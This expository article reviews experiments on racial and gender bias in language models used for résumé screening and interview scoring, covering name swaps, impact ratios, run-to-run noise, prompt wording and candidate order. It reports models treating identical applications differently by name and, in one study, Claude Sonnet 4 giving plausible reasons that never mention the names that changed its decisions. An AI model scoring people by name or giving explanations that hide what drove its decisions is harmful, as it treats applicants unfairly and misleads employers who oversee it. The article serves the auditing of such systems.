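A name-swap experiment tests whether a screener treats the same application differently under a different name. The method is older than language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a name typical of white or Black Americans. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the callback rate was about 6.5% for Black names and about 3.2 percentage points higher for white names, a relative difference of about 50%. That corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.67.

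The test is easier to control with a language model. An employer might notice two identical résumés under different names, but software that scores applications separately has no access to the other copy. Researchers can therefore compare both versions of every résumé, and only the pairs with different decisions carry information about the effect of the names. If *b* pairs pass only under the white name and *c* pairs pass only under the Black name, McNemar's test calculates

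(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo passed only the white-named version of the résumé in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443. These counts give a test statistic of 186, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

### Bloomberg's rankings

In March 2024 Bloomberg published a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that used the four-fifths rule. The reporters had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs: HR specialist, software engineer, retail manager and financial analyst. Their list of 800 names had 100 for men and 100 for women in each of four groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian). They assigned the résumés one name from each of the eight combinations and shuffled the order. The model then ranked the eight candidates 1,000 times per job, and the reporters counted how often each group came first. FlowingData's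 *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favored some groups enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination.

In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, written for the recruiting company interviewing.io, Lerner reanalyzed the published data with a chi-squared test of all eight groups at once. With GPT-3.5, the differences between groups were far larger than chance would explain for financial analysts and HR specialists, but were not significant for software engineers (*p* = 0.47) or retail managers (*p* = 0.22). With GPT-4, the differences were not significant for any job, though the result for HR specialists was close (*p* = 0.06).

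The software engineering result shows how the two methods can disagree. Bloomberg wrote that Black women's names came first 11% of the time, "36% less frequently than the best-performing group." Taken literally, this puts the best group at about 17% and the ratio at 0.64, but a gap that large in 1,000 rankings would have been significant on Lerner's test. The figures are consistent if the best group came first 36% *more* often than Black women, at about 15%, for a ratio of about 0.74. Either ratio fails the four-fifths rule, but if a model picked the winner from eight groups at random 1,000 times, the result would also fail about two-thirds of the time. The group picked most often would typically come first about 141 times and the group picked least often about 109 times, a ratio of 0.77.

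Lerner's conclusion that "ChatGPT isn't racist" goes too far in the other direction. Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems* reports that Asian women's names came first for the analyst job more than twice as often as Black men's. The ratio was therefore below 0.5, and chance can't plausibly explain that job's results. Lerner also concedes that 10,000 rankings might have revealed biases in GPT-4 that 1,000 did not.

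### Embeddings, teachers and 361,000 résumés

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on Mistral-7B. They added 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, to 554 real résumés, using the surname Williams throughout. For each of 571 job descriptions, they selected the 10% of résumés with the most similar embeddings, then used chi-squared tests to check whether the groups were equally represented. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for each model in each of nine occupations. White names were favored in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%, while men's names were favored in 52% and women's in 11%. White men's names were favored over Black men's in all 27 tests.

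These figures count significant tests, regardless of the size of the gap in each. In their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) wrote that Black men's names were selected 0% of the time compared with white men's, although the experiment had found only that their selection rate was lower in every test. The original study reports differences in selection rates but no impact ratios.

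In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application, for men and women in four racial or ethnic groups. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, with smaller racial differences for Mistral's models. Gaebler and colleagues reported these differences in average ratings in standard deviations, and calculated impact ratios separately,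 on the original applications.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned work histories, education, skills and names at random rather than pairing identical résumés, and relied on the large sample to balance the other traits across names. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The overall difference between Black and white candidates was only 0.07 points, so an employer that compared candidates by race alone would have found almost no difference.

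Such small differences matter only near a cut-off. At a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. An and colleagues did not compute an impact ratio, but if the four groups were equal in size, the ratio of Black men's pass rate to Black women's would be about 0.91. The version published in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70B. All five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the same researchers.

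### Newer models

The models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* covers 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, with 24,024 pairs of Black- and white-named profiles per model and twice as many pairs of male- and female-named profiles. The names come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and a larger 2022 experiment on Fortune 500 employers by Kline, Rose and Walters. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points and men's names by 1.9. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names and four showed no significant difference. Of the 12 later models compared by sex, ten favored women's names and none significantly favored men's.

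The study does not report impact ratios, but its callback rates and gaps are enough to estimate them. The table shows a selection.

| Model and comparison | Callback rate | Names favored | Impact ratio | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 91% | White, by 2.1 points | 0.98 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 42% | Black, by 3.0 points | 0.93 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b, race | 13% | Neither | 0.99 | 11.7% |
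| GPT-5.4-mini, race | 78% | Neither | 1.00 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1, race | 65% | Black, by 1.6 points | 0.98 | 5.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, sex | 25% | Women's, by 5.8 points | 0.79 | 10.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's ratio for men is the only one in the study below 0.8. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones. This difference is highly statistically significant, but it barely lowers the ratio because the model passed nearly everyone.

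GPT-oss-120b showed no overall racial preference, but it gave different answers to the two versions in almost 12% of pairs (last column), about equally often in each direction. Either particular names changed its answers in ways that canceled out, or its answers varied between calls regardless of the names. The data can't distinguish these explanations because the model was called only once per version.

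### Why the direction differs

Some of these experiments found an advantage for white or men's names, and others found the reverse. The experiments differed in almost every design choice, so comparing their headline results can't identify the cause of the disagreement. Comparing conditions within a single experiment is more informative.

The generation of the model explains part of the difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave every model the same prompt, so the shift from GPT-3.5-turbo to later models probably comes from the models themselves. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the teacher study, that developers' efforts to correct bias in the final stages of training may have pushed the models toward favoring women and minorities. None of these experiments compared a model before and after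 that training, and the evidence that results changed between generations rests on a single 2023 model.

Model generation also can't explain why studies of GPT-3.5 disagree. The January 2024 version favored women and minorities in the teacher study, while An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found one for Black and women's names. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé experiments that both used the June 2023 version, yet one found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found neither.

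Ranking can make a preference look larger than scoring does. Suppose a model's scores for eight equally good résumés vary randomly along a bell curve, and one group's names lower its score by 0.15 standard deviations. That group would come first about 10.0% of the time and each of the others about 12.9%, for a ratio of 0.78. With a cut-off that half of the others pass, the same penalty would give a ratio of 0.88. The ratio is lower under ranking because coming first among eight is in effect a stricter cut-off. This may help explain why Bloomberg's ratios were so low, but it does not explain why the preference would change direction.

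The choice of names can reverse the result. Wilson and Caliskan's main test used white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, in line with the relative sizes of the two populations. They then repeated the test with white names that were as rare as the Black ones, keeping the same models, résumés and job descriptions. Black names had the advantage in 52% of these tests and white names in 22%. The embeddings were apparently sensitive to how common a name is as well as to its racial associations. The first set of names is closer to what real applicants would experience, since white applicants tend to have more common names, but the second is better for isolating a reaction to race.

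The choice of comparison group can also change how a result is interpreted. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless control. A model listed as Gemini-fast scored an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A researcher who compared only Black names with the nameless version could have mistaken this general penalty for racial bias.

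Changing the prompt made little difference in the two experiments that tested this. An and colleagues added real job postings, with and without an equal-opportunity statement, and found similar results. Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt four ways, removed the interview transcripts, told the model to follow EEOC guidelines, and replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The preferences persisted under every change, though they tested only GPT-3.5 this way.

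The wording of the job advertisement can matter more. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. When the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", men averaged 6.85 and women 6.72. When it used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. The job titles also differed between the two sets, but most of the change in women's scores remained when the models were given only the descriptions. Black candidates scored 1.3 points higher than white candidates when advertisements included equal-opportunity language, but only 0.1 points higher when they stressed cultural fit and tradition. Bloomberg's results also varied by job, with women's names doing best for the HR role.

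An employer therefore can't infer the direction of bias in its own screening from a published experiment, even one that tested the same model. It needs to test its own model and prompt with its own job advertisements and more than one set of names.

### What else a name signals

A name may suggest social class, age, religion or an immigrant background as well as race and sex. If the Black names in an experiment are also more typical of poorer families than the white names, a lower score could be a reaction to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names, but they studied employers in Boston and Chicago, and a language model could have learned different associations.

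Gaebler and colleagues checked whether the models could identify the race and sex that each name was meant to signal, and in most cases the models did so more than 90% of the time. This confirms that the names signaled race and sex, but they may also have signaled other traits, such as class. To separate race from class, a researcher could vary class within each race, for instance by choosing names whose bearers' parents had different levels of education. Kitahara and Yamaguchi avoided the problem by stating each candidate's race and sex. But real résumés rarely state an applicant's race, and a model may respond differently to an explicit label than to a name.

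Gaebler and colleagues used a statistical model to choose the 20 full names that most strongly predicted each group, but many real applicants have names that are common in several groups. An experiment that uses only distinctive names may therefore overstate the effect of names on the average applicant.

Uncertainty about whether a model is reacting to a name's association with race or with class matters more for disparate treatment, where the reason for a decision is central, than for adverse impact. A model that penalizes names common among Black applicants can lower their selection rate in either case.

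### A name effect and a low ratio are different findings

A model can ignore names and still fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose 400 white and 400 Black applicants apply for a job, and the model passes 60% of candidates from a list of well-known universities and 30% of everyone else. If 200 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black applicants attended those universities, 180 white applicants (45%) and 138 Black applicants (34.5%) pass, for an impact ratio of 0.77. Swapping the names would not change these results, because the model ignores them. The employer would have to show that the preference for those universities is related to the job. Lerner's own test gives some reason to doubt that it is. GPT-4 overestimated how often engineers from top schools passed technical interviews, and its scores overall were barely better than guessing.

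A model can also penalize names without failing the four-fifths rule. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants are equally qualified, and the model passes 500 of the white applicants and 460 of the Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.92, which satisfies the rule, and the difference is not statistically significant (*z* = 1.8). The employer then rescores the Black applicants' résumés under white names, and 500 pass. Fifty résumés pass only under the white name and ten pass only under the original one, so McNemar's test statistic is 25, far above the threshold of 3.84. Comparing each résumé with itself removes the differences between applicants that obscured the effect in the *z*-test. The name swap therefore provides evidence of disparate treatment that the four-fifths rule and the *z*-test both missed.

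Both measures are available for one real pool, the teacher applications. When names were swapped, GPT-3.5 rated Black and Hispanic candidates higher than white ones. But on the original applications, white applicants were more likely to receive a rating of at least 4, though less likely to receive a 5. At a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. Gaebler and colleagues caution that the ratios between these rates are imprecise, but a preference for minority names evidently does not guarantee minority applicants a higher selection rate at every cut-off.

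Removing names and pronouns from the original applications barely changed the impact ratios. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex fairly accurately from the remaining text. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", and men's more often used "repaired" and "competed". *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers may infer gender from such signals when a résumé has no name. A name swap leaves this wording in place, so it can't measure how the wording affects a model's output.

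### Auditing individual decisions

An employer can measure how much names affect its four-fifths ratio by rescoring its real applicants under other names. Suppose 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants pass, for a ratio of 0.76. If 41% of the Black applicants pass when their résumés carry white names, names account for 3 points of the 12-point gap, and the other 9 come from the rest of the résumés. Without the name effect, the ratio would be 0.82.

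Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes making this comparison for every decision. The method scores a candidate, replaces the information that reveals a protected characteristic with the value for the advantaged group, and scores the candidate again. If *s*(*x*) is the original score and *s*(*x*′) is the new one, the shift is

Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)

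A negative shift means the protected information lowered the score. The software flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and lists flagged decisions for human review with the largest shifts first.

Barach tested the method on logistic regressions, which are much simpler than language models, using two public datasets. In the first, Adult, the regression used sex, race, age, education and work to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and a positive prediction stood in for advancing a candidate. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's was only 0.078. Replacing the protected information changed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that became passes. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

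After Barach reversed every flagged decision, the ratio for women rose to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Most of the remaining disparity came through education, hours worked and other information that the audit treated as legitimate. The disparity divides the same way in the example of the 12-point gap, and this division shows why an audit of individual decisions can't replace the impact ratio. An employer that corrected every flagged decision would still have to justify the rest of the disparity.

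Some of the results need more explanation. Men's scores on the Adult dataset averaged 7.5 points higher than their counterfactual scores, although a man's sex should add nothing if the comparison is with the advantaged group. In Barach's worked example, a woman's score rises by 38.1 points, but the three listed reasons account for only 21.5 of those points. Barach acknowledges that the explanations come from a simplified model of the scorer. An applicant who used them to contest a rejection would need to know how much they leave out.

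A further problem in applying the method to a language model is deciding what to replace. An auditor can change a name or a pronoun, but a university or a career history may both reveal a characteristic such as race and be a qualification for the job. Gaebler and colleagues replaced every college with a similar one, which removed a possible signal of race along with any real difference in education.

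The second problem is that the model's answers can vary between calls. Suppose a borderline candidate passes 60% of the time whatever name is on the résumé. One call under each name would give different decisions 48% of the time, and the audit would flag a change that the name did not cause. An auditor would need about 390 calls under each name to distinguish a true pass rate of 60% from one of 50% with 80% power. Group averages require far fewer calls per candidate, because variation between calls largely cancels out over hundreds of candidates. An auditor could start with group averages, rescore some unaltered résumés to measure how often decisions change without a swap, and save the repeated calls for rejected candidates near the cut-off.

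## Experiments that repeat the run or change the prompt

An auditor needs to know how much a model's results vary when nothing about the candidate changes before attributing a difference to the candidate's name. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured this variation by repeating the same request, or by changing only the prompt, the order of the candidates or the layout of the résumé.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

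Even at a temperature of 0, rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. But a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total every time, so something must change the order from one request to the next.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which explains that a provider's servers process requests from many customers together and that the number of requests in the group affects how the hardware divides up the arithmetic. An applicant's score can therefore depend on how busy the server was, even if the employer puts each résumé in its own prompt.

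*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ruled out this cause by sending requests one at a time, and studied another. Servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. Reusing it changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which changes the arithmetic. Hiring software is well suited to this reuse because every prompt can begin with the same instructions and job description. The first applicant's score may then come from slightly different arithmetic than everyone else's.

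Providers can prevent this variation, but doing so slows their servers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), when a server was handling 11 requests, making one of them exactly reproducible cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why reproducible processing is mostly limited to debugging. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes. An employer could save this identifier with each score.

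### How often scores change on a second run

*Fairness Is Not Enough* had AI models rate the same résumés in three separate runs. It used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement between runs. The correlation was at least 0.90 for three models and between 0.75 and 0.90 for most of the others, but agreement was poor for one version each of Grok and Le Chat. Several models ranked the résumés more consistently than they scored them. With such a model, repeating the run would change who advances less for an employer that takes the top ten candidates than for an employer that uses a fixed cut-off score.

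Many candidates can get different decisions from two runs even when the runs' scores are highly correlated. If scores follow a bell curve and the top half of candidates pass, the share who get different decisions is arccos(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between the two runs. That share is about 14% when *r* is 0.90 and 23% when it is 0.75.

Scores can be steadier than this on other tasks. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read 11,020 sets of fan comments and predicted how each fan had rated the experience. It predicted the same rating in all three runs for 80.9% of the sets, and nearly all the others varied by one point.

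Switching models can also change many decisions. In *AutoScreen-FW*, three OpenAI models judged the same résumés and gave differing final judgments for 39% of them. An employer that switches models will probably reject some people whom the old model would have passed, even if both models come from the same developer.

### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues designed *AgentFairBench* to measure the effect of names and the run-to-run noise in the same experiment. They wrote fictitious profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage that gave no indication of race or sex. They then made six matched versions of each profile, with names typical of white, Black or Hispanic men or women. The models received every version in a separate request. For each of the 24 hiring profiles, a model decided whether to advance the candidate and gave a score from 0 to 100.

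The experiment collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Haiku, Sonnet and Fable from Anthropic, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It used five versions of the prompt. The first asked for a decision directly, and the second told the model to reason step by step. The third added instructions about as long as those in the second but didn't ask for reasoning. The fourth told the model to imagine a debate between an advocate and a skeptical reviewer, and the fifth let it ask for more information. Haiku and Llama received all five prompts for all three tasks. The reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring, with the direct and debate prompts. This gives 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, which Morla and colleagues call cells.

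They also sent identical requests two or three times each to measure the noise. Their published figures imply that two identical hiring requests with the direct prompt typically produced scores about 5.2 points apart for Haiku, 2.6 for Sonnet and 2.0 for Fable. These three models ran at whatever temperature the software set. Llama ran at temperature 0 and often repeated its scores exactly. In a separate check, however, three identical requests to a locally run open model at temperature 0 still produced two different decisions.

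With the direct prompt, the highest and lowest of Haiku's six scores for a profile were 11.6 points apart on average. Noise alone could account for this spread, so it is not evidence that the names affected the scores. On a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 1.13σ for two scores and 2.53σ for six, which is about 2.25 times as wide. Since two identical requests differed by 5.2 points, six would be expected to have a range of about 11.8 points.

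Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft. They compared a six-group range with a two-run difference, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as a substantial disparity. Nearly all of that ratio came from comparing six scores with two. They prove that adding groups can only increase the range, whatever the distribution of the scores. The same problem affects yes/no decisions. If a model advances a candidate 10% of the time regardless of name, two requests will disagree 18% of the time, but six will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

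To look for a consistent preference, the researchers shuffled the six group labels within each matched set 10,000 times. They averaged each group's scores over all the profiles and measured the gap between the highest and lowest averages, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the range of scores within a set. A small penalty that recurs across many profiles can show up in these averages even if it barely widens the range for any one profile.

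After correction for the number of tests, four of the 34 cells showed a consistent difference among the groups. All four were in hiring: Sonnet with both prompts, Fable with the debate prompt and Llama with the direct one. White men's names had the lowest average in each, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group. The group effect was at most about a third as large as the noise, measured in standard deviations. Two other Llama cells had ranges wider than the estimated noise but no consistent order among the groups.

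The ordering has some independent support. Morla and colleagues wrote half of the hiring profiles after collecting results for the other half, and white men's names came last in both halves when results were pooled across models and prompts. If all six groups were equally likely to come last, this would happen one time in 36. But each group had only five names, so the experiment can't separate the effect of race and sex from that of the particular names. People who rated the names also found white men's names harder to pronounce than those of all but one of the other groups.

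The ratio of advancement rates fell below four-fifths in one cell. With the direct prompt, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of versions with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. This cell also had the strongest evidence of a consistent difference in scores. Morla and colleagues nevertheless call the ratio a screening statistic, not an adverse-impact finding. They chose the 24 profiles to cover strong, borderline and weak candidates, so the profiles don't represent any employer's applicants. They add that the four-fifths rule doesn't account for sampling error and easily flags results in samples this small.

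With two requests per version, the rates correspond to 24 and 31 passes out of 48, a difference of seven decisions. If the experiment had included another 24 candidates so strong that Sonnet always advanced them, the totals would have been 72 and 79 out of 96. The ratio would have risen from 0.77 to 0.91, even though the model would have made the same decisions about the original candidates. The ratio for a real job depends on how many applicants are near the borderline, which can't be determined from invented profiles.

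The ratio also changed with the prompt. When Sonnet received the same 24 profiles with the debate prompt, the lowest ratio was 0.88. Part of the change may be noise because there were so few decisions.

### Adding details about the employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025) report a larger change in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models up to 120 real résumés from information technology workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the instructions appeared to work, and the gaps between groups were small.

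Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic. They named the employer, either Meta or General Motors, and added a description of its culture from its careers page. The Meta prompts also included job locations. Some prompts told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Each entry in the table is white candidates' interview rate divided by Black candidates' rate for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, calculated from about 220 decisions per race.

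| Instruction against bias | Simple prompt | Meta's details | GM's details and a strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination is illegal | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Do not discriminate for or against any group | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Check for hidden assumptions | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Long statement on neutrality | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

An audit with the simple prompt would have found no violation of the four-fifths rule, whichever instruction the employer used. With Meta's details in the prompt, the model violated the rule under three of the four instructions, and White candidates had the lower rate each time.

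Some of the drop in the ratio comes from stricter screening. Averaged across the four instructions, the pass rates were 86% for white candidates and 88% for Black candidates with the simple prompt, and 34% and 46% with the prompt that included Meta's details. As the earlier bell-curve example showed, a lower pass rate reduces the ratio even if the groups' scores stay the same distance apart. But in the bell-curve model, stricter screening alone would have reduced the ratio only to about 0.92. The ratio of the average rates was 0.75, so the preference itself must have grown.

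The size of the gap was hard to predict. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes or no with Meta's details in the prompt, it selected Black candidates for interviews 8.4 percentage points more often than white candidates, averaged over the four instructions. Asking it to give its reasoning first reduced the gap to almost nothing, and adding the top-10% standard brought it back to 7.4 points. Asking GPT-4o for its reasoning narrowed the gap less, from 6.6 points to 3.9.

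The added details increased the group gap from near zero to more than 10 points for some models, but did not generally reverse its direction. Wherever they produced a clear gap, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but the gap remained about as large after they removed that language.

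Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 gave different decisions for 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker, giving plausible reasons each time.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. They identified patterns of activity that differed by race or sex, then held those patterns at a neutral midpoint while the model read each résumé. When Mistral was given Meta's details, the lower group's rate rose to between 90% and 97% of the higher group's, depending on the instruction. An employer can do this only if it runs the model itself, because hosted services don't normally give customers access to the internal calculations.

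### The order of candidates

When a prompt asks a model to compare candidates, their order can also affect its choice. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of résumés for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman's name in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions. Women's names had the advantage with every model and in every profession, though the difference for carpenters was not significant.

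If each choice counts as a selection, the ratio for men is 43.1/56.9, or 0.76. But when the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 10, women's names scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and the difference was not significant for any individual model. If the scores followed a bell curve and half of the women passed the cut-off, the ratio would be about 0.93. As in the earlier comparison of ranking and scoring, the same preference can violate the four-fifths rule when models choose between résumés but satisfy it when they score each one separately.

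The résumé format also affected the size of the gap. Adding a line stating the candidate's sex raised the share of choices favoring women to 58.9%. The gap disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label the men and women received. None of these changes reversed the overall preference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites other work in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions when it assessed candidates, and suggests that the direction of the preference may depend on how the task is worded.

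The order of the candidates mattered more than their sex in Rozado's experiment. The 22 models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of them favored that position. Rozado balanced the order across pairs, but an employer's software might list candidates by application date or by an earlier score, and either could differ between men and women.

Suppose the effects of order and sex add up. The model would then choose a woman listed first about 70% of the time and a woman listed second about 43% of the time. If women were second in three-quarters of the pairs, the model would choose men and women almost equally often, and the impact ratio would be near 1.0 despite the preference for women's names. If women were always second, the ratio for women would be about 0.77. Changing the order could thus reverse the gap between the groups even if the model's response to names stayed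 the same.

The first position isn't always better. In the pairs that Roy and colleagues tested, the second position was better. When they gave the same models four résumés in all 24 possible orders, the strongest candidate had the best chance in last place. Rozado tested different models and used closely matched résumés, while one candidate in each of Roy and colleagues' pairs was better qualified. Either difference might explain the opposite results. An auditor who compares each pair in both orders doesn't need to know in advance which position a model favors.

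### Small edits to résumés

List order doesn't affect embedding filters, but small changes in the text can. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four embedding models to rank résumés against 154 job postings. They edited one résumé at a time and measured how often a résumé in the top *n* dropped out after the edit. When *n* was five, changing the name to one associated with another sex or race pushed out 46% of the résumés on average.

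That figure alone does not show severe bias, because the rankings moved about as much in a control test. For the control, Seshadri and colleagues replaced names with others from the same group, such as one white woman's name with another, matched for how common the names were. Replacing the line breaks in a résumé with spaces could change the rankings even more. With the mistral-embed model, this pushed out 73% of the top five. When hundreds of résumés compete for five places, the scores near the top can be so close that almost any edit changes the result.

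These edits changed individual rankings, but showing that one group did worse requires comparing the two directions of the swap. With mistral-embed, 63% of the top five dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, compared with 28% when a woman's name became a man's. The other three models were more sensitive to the change from a woman's name to a man's, so the direction of the gap depended on the embedding model. In the top 10% of résumés, white men were the largest group for 73% of job postings with mistral-embed, while white women were the largest group for 48% with Cohere's embed-english-v3.0.

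Generative models can also be sensitive to layout. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictitious candidates and wrote each candidate's résumé in five ways. The original used bullet points. One version added redundant sentences, another turned the bullets into paragraphs, a third polished the prose in the style of an AI assistant, and a fourth imitated the errors software makes when extracting text from a document. Automatic checks removed versions that changed the candidate's qualifications.

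Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores to see which of two candidates ranked higher. Changing the presentation changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the model that was best at identifying the stronger candidate, the result still changed in 29.6% of comparisons. A fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design, so some of the changes would do little harm, but many involved candidates whose qualifications did differ.

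Chen and Xiao did not compare demographic groups. Their results would matter for adverse impact if groups presented their résumés differently, for example because one group was more likely to use an AI writing assistant. An employer can check this by putting all résumés into the same plain format, scoring them again and comparing the impact ratios.

Roy and colleagues also found large differences between individual scores without a significant difference between groups. They compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with other Indian surnames. GPT-OSS-120B scored one information technology résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, from the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Some differences favored the protected group. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored a legal résumé 78 under Sneha Yadav, which the study put in the protected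 category, and 55 under Sneha Jha. Roy and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, so the cases show how far apart two scores can be but not how often this happens.

### Auditing the prompt the employer uses

Mistral's results show the danger of auditing a shortened prompt. The test should use the exact prompt from real screening, including the company description, the job advertisement, the instructions against bias and any statement about how selective to be.

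If recruiters write their own versions of the prompt, the number an audit needs to cover depends on the model. The résumés stayed the same across the four anti-bias instructions with Meta's details, so those results give a rough estimate of the prompt part of the variance formula. For Mistral, the estimate is 0.014, nearly three times the figure in the earlier sampling plan, which means a typical error of about 12% in the impact ratio. For Gemma-2 27B, an open model from Google, it is about 0.0003, which means a typical error of less than 2%. Both figures include some run-to-run noise, and four instructions are too few for a precise estimate. Still, an auditor who tested only Gemma might conclude that one prompt is enough, which would be badly wrong for Mistral.

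A prompt audit needs to rerun unaltered résumés and also swap names within a group, which shows how much the model reacts to names in general. If swapping names between groups changes no more decisions than these two controls do, and the changes favor each group equally often, the audit has found instability but no evidence of a group preference.

The employer should record the software that turns uploaded documents into text, along with the prompt and the model version. A software update that changes only the line breaks could rearrange a shortlist, and an auditor who knew only the prompt and the model could not explain the change.

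## Studies of interview scoring

Unlike résumé screening, interview scoring begins with a speech recognizer that transcribes what the candidate says. A language model then uses a rubric to score the transcript on each competency, the software adds up the scores, and the employer applies a cut-off to the total. A gap between groups can enter at any of these steps, and the employer can't tell which one from the final impact ratio.

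Much of the research on automated interviews concerns older software that vendors trained on interviews people had already rated, so that it learned which words went with high ratings. A language model usually receives only instructions and a rubric, so findings about the older software may not apply to it.

### Errors in the transcript

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

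word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognizers from five companies on more than 2,000 samples from recorded interviews with Black and white Americans (Stanford News, 2020). The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. At those rates, the transcript of a 200-word answer would have about 70 errors for a Black candidate and 38 for a white one. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so the cause was how the systems processed sound rather than the speakers' choice of words.

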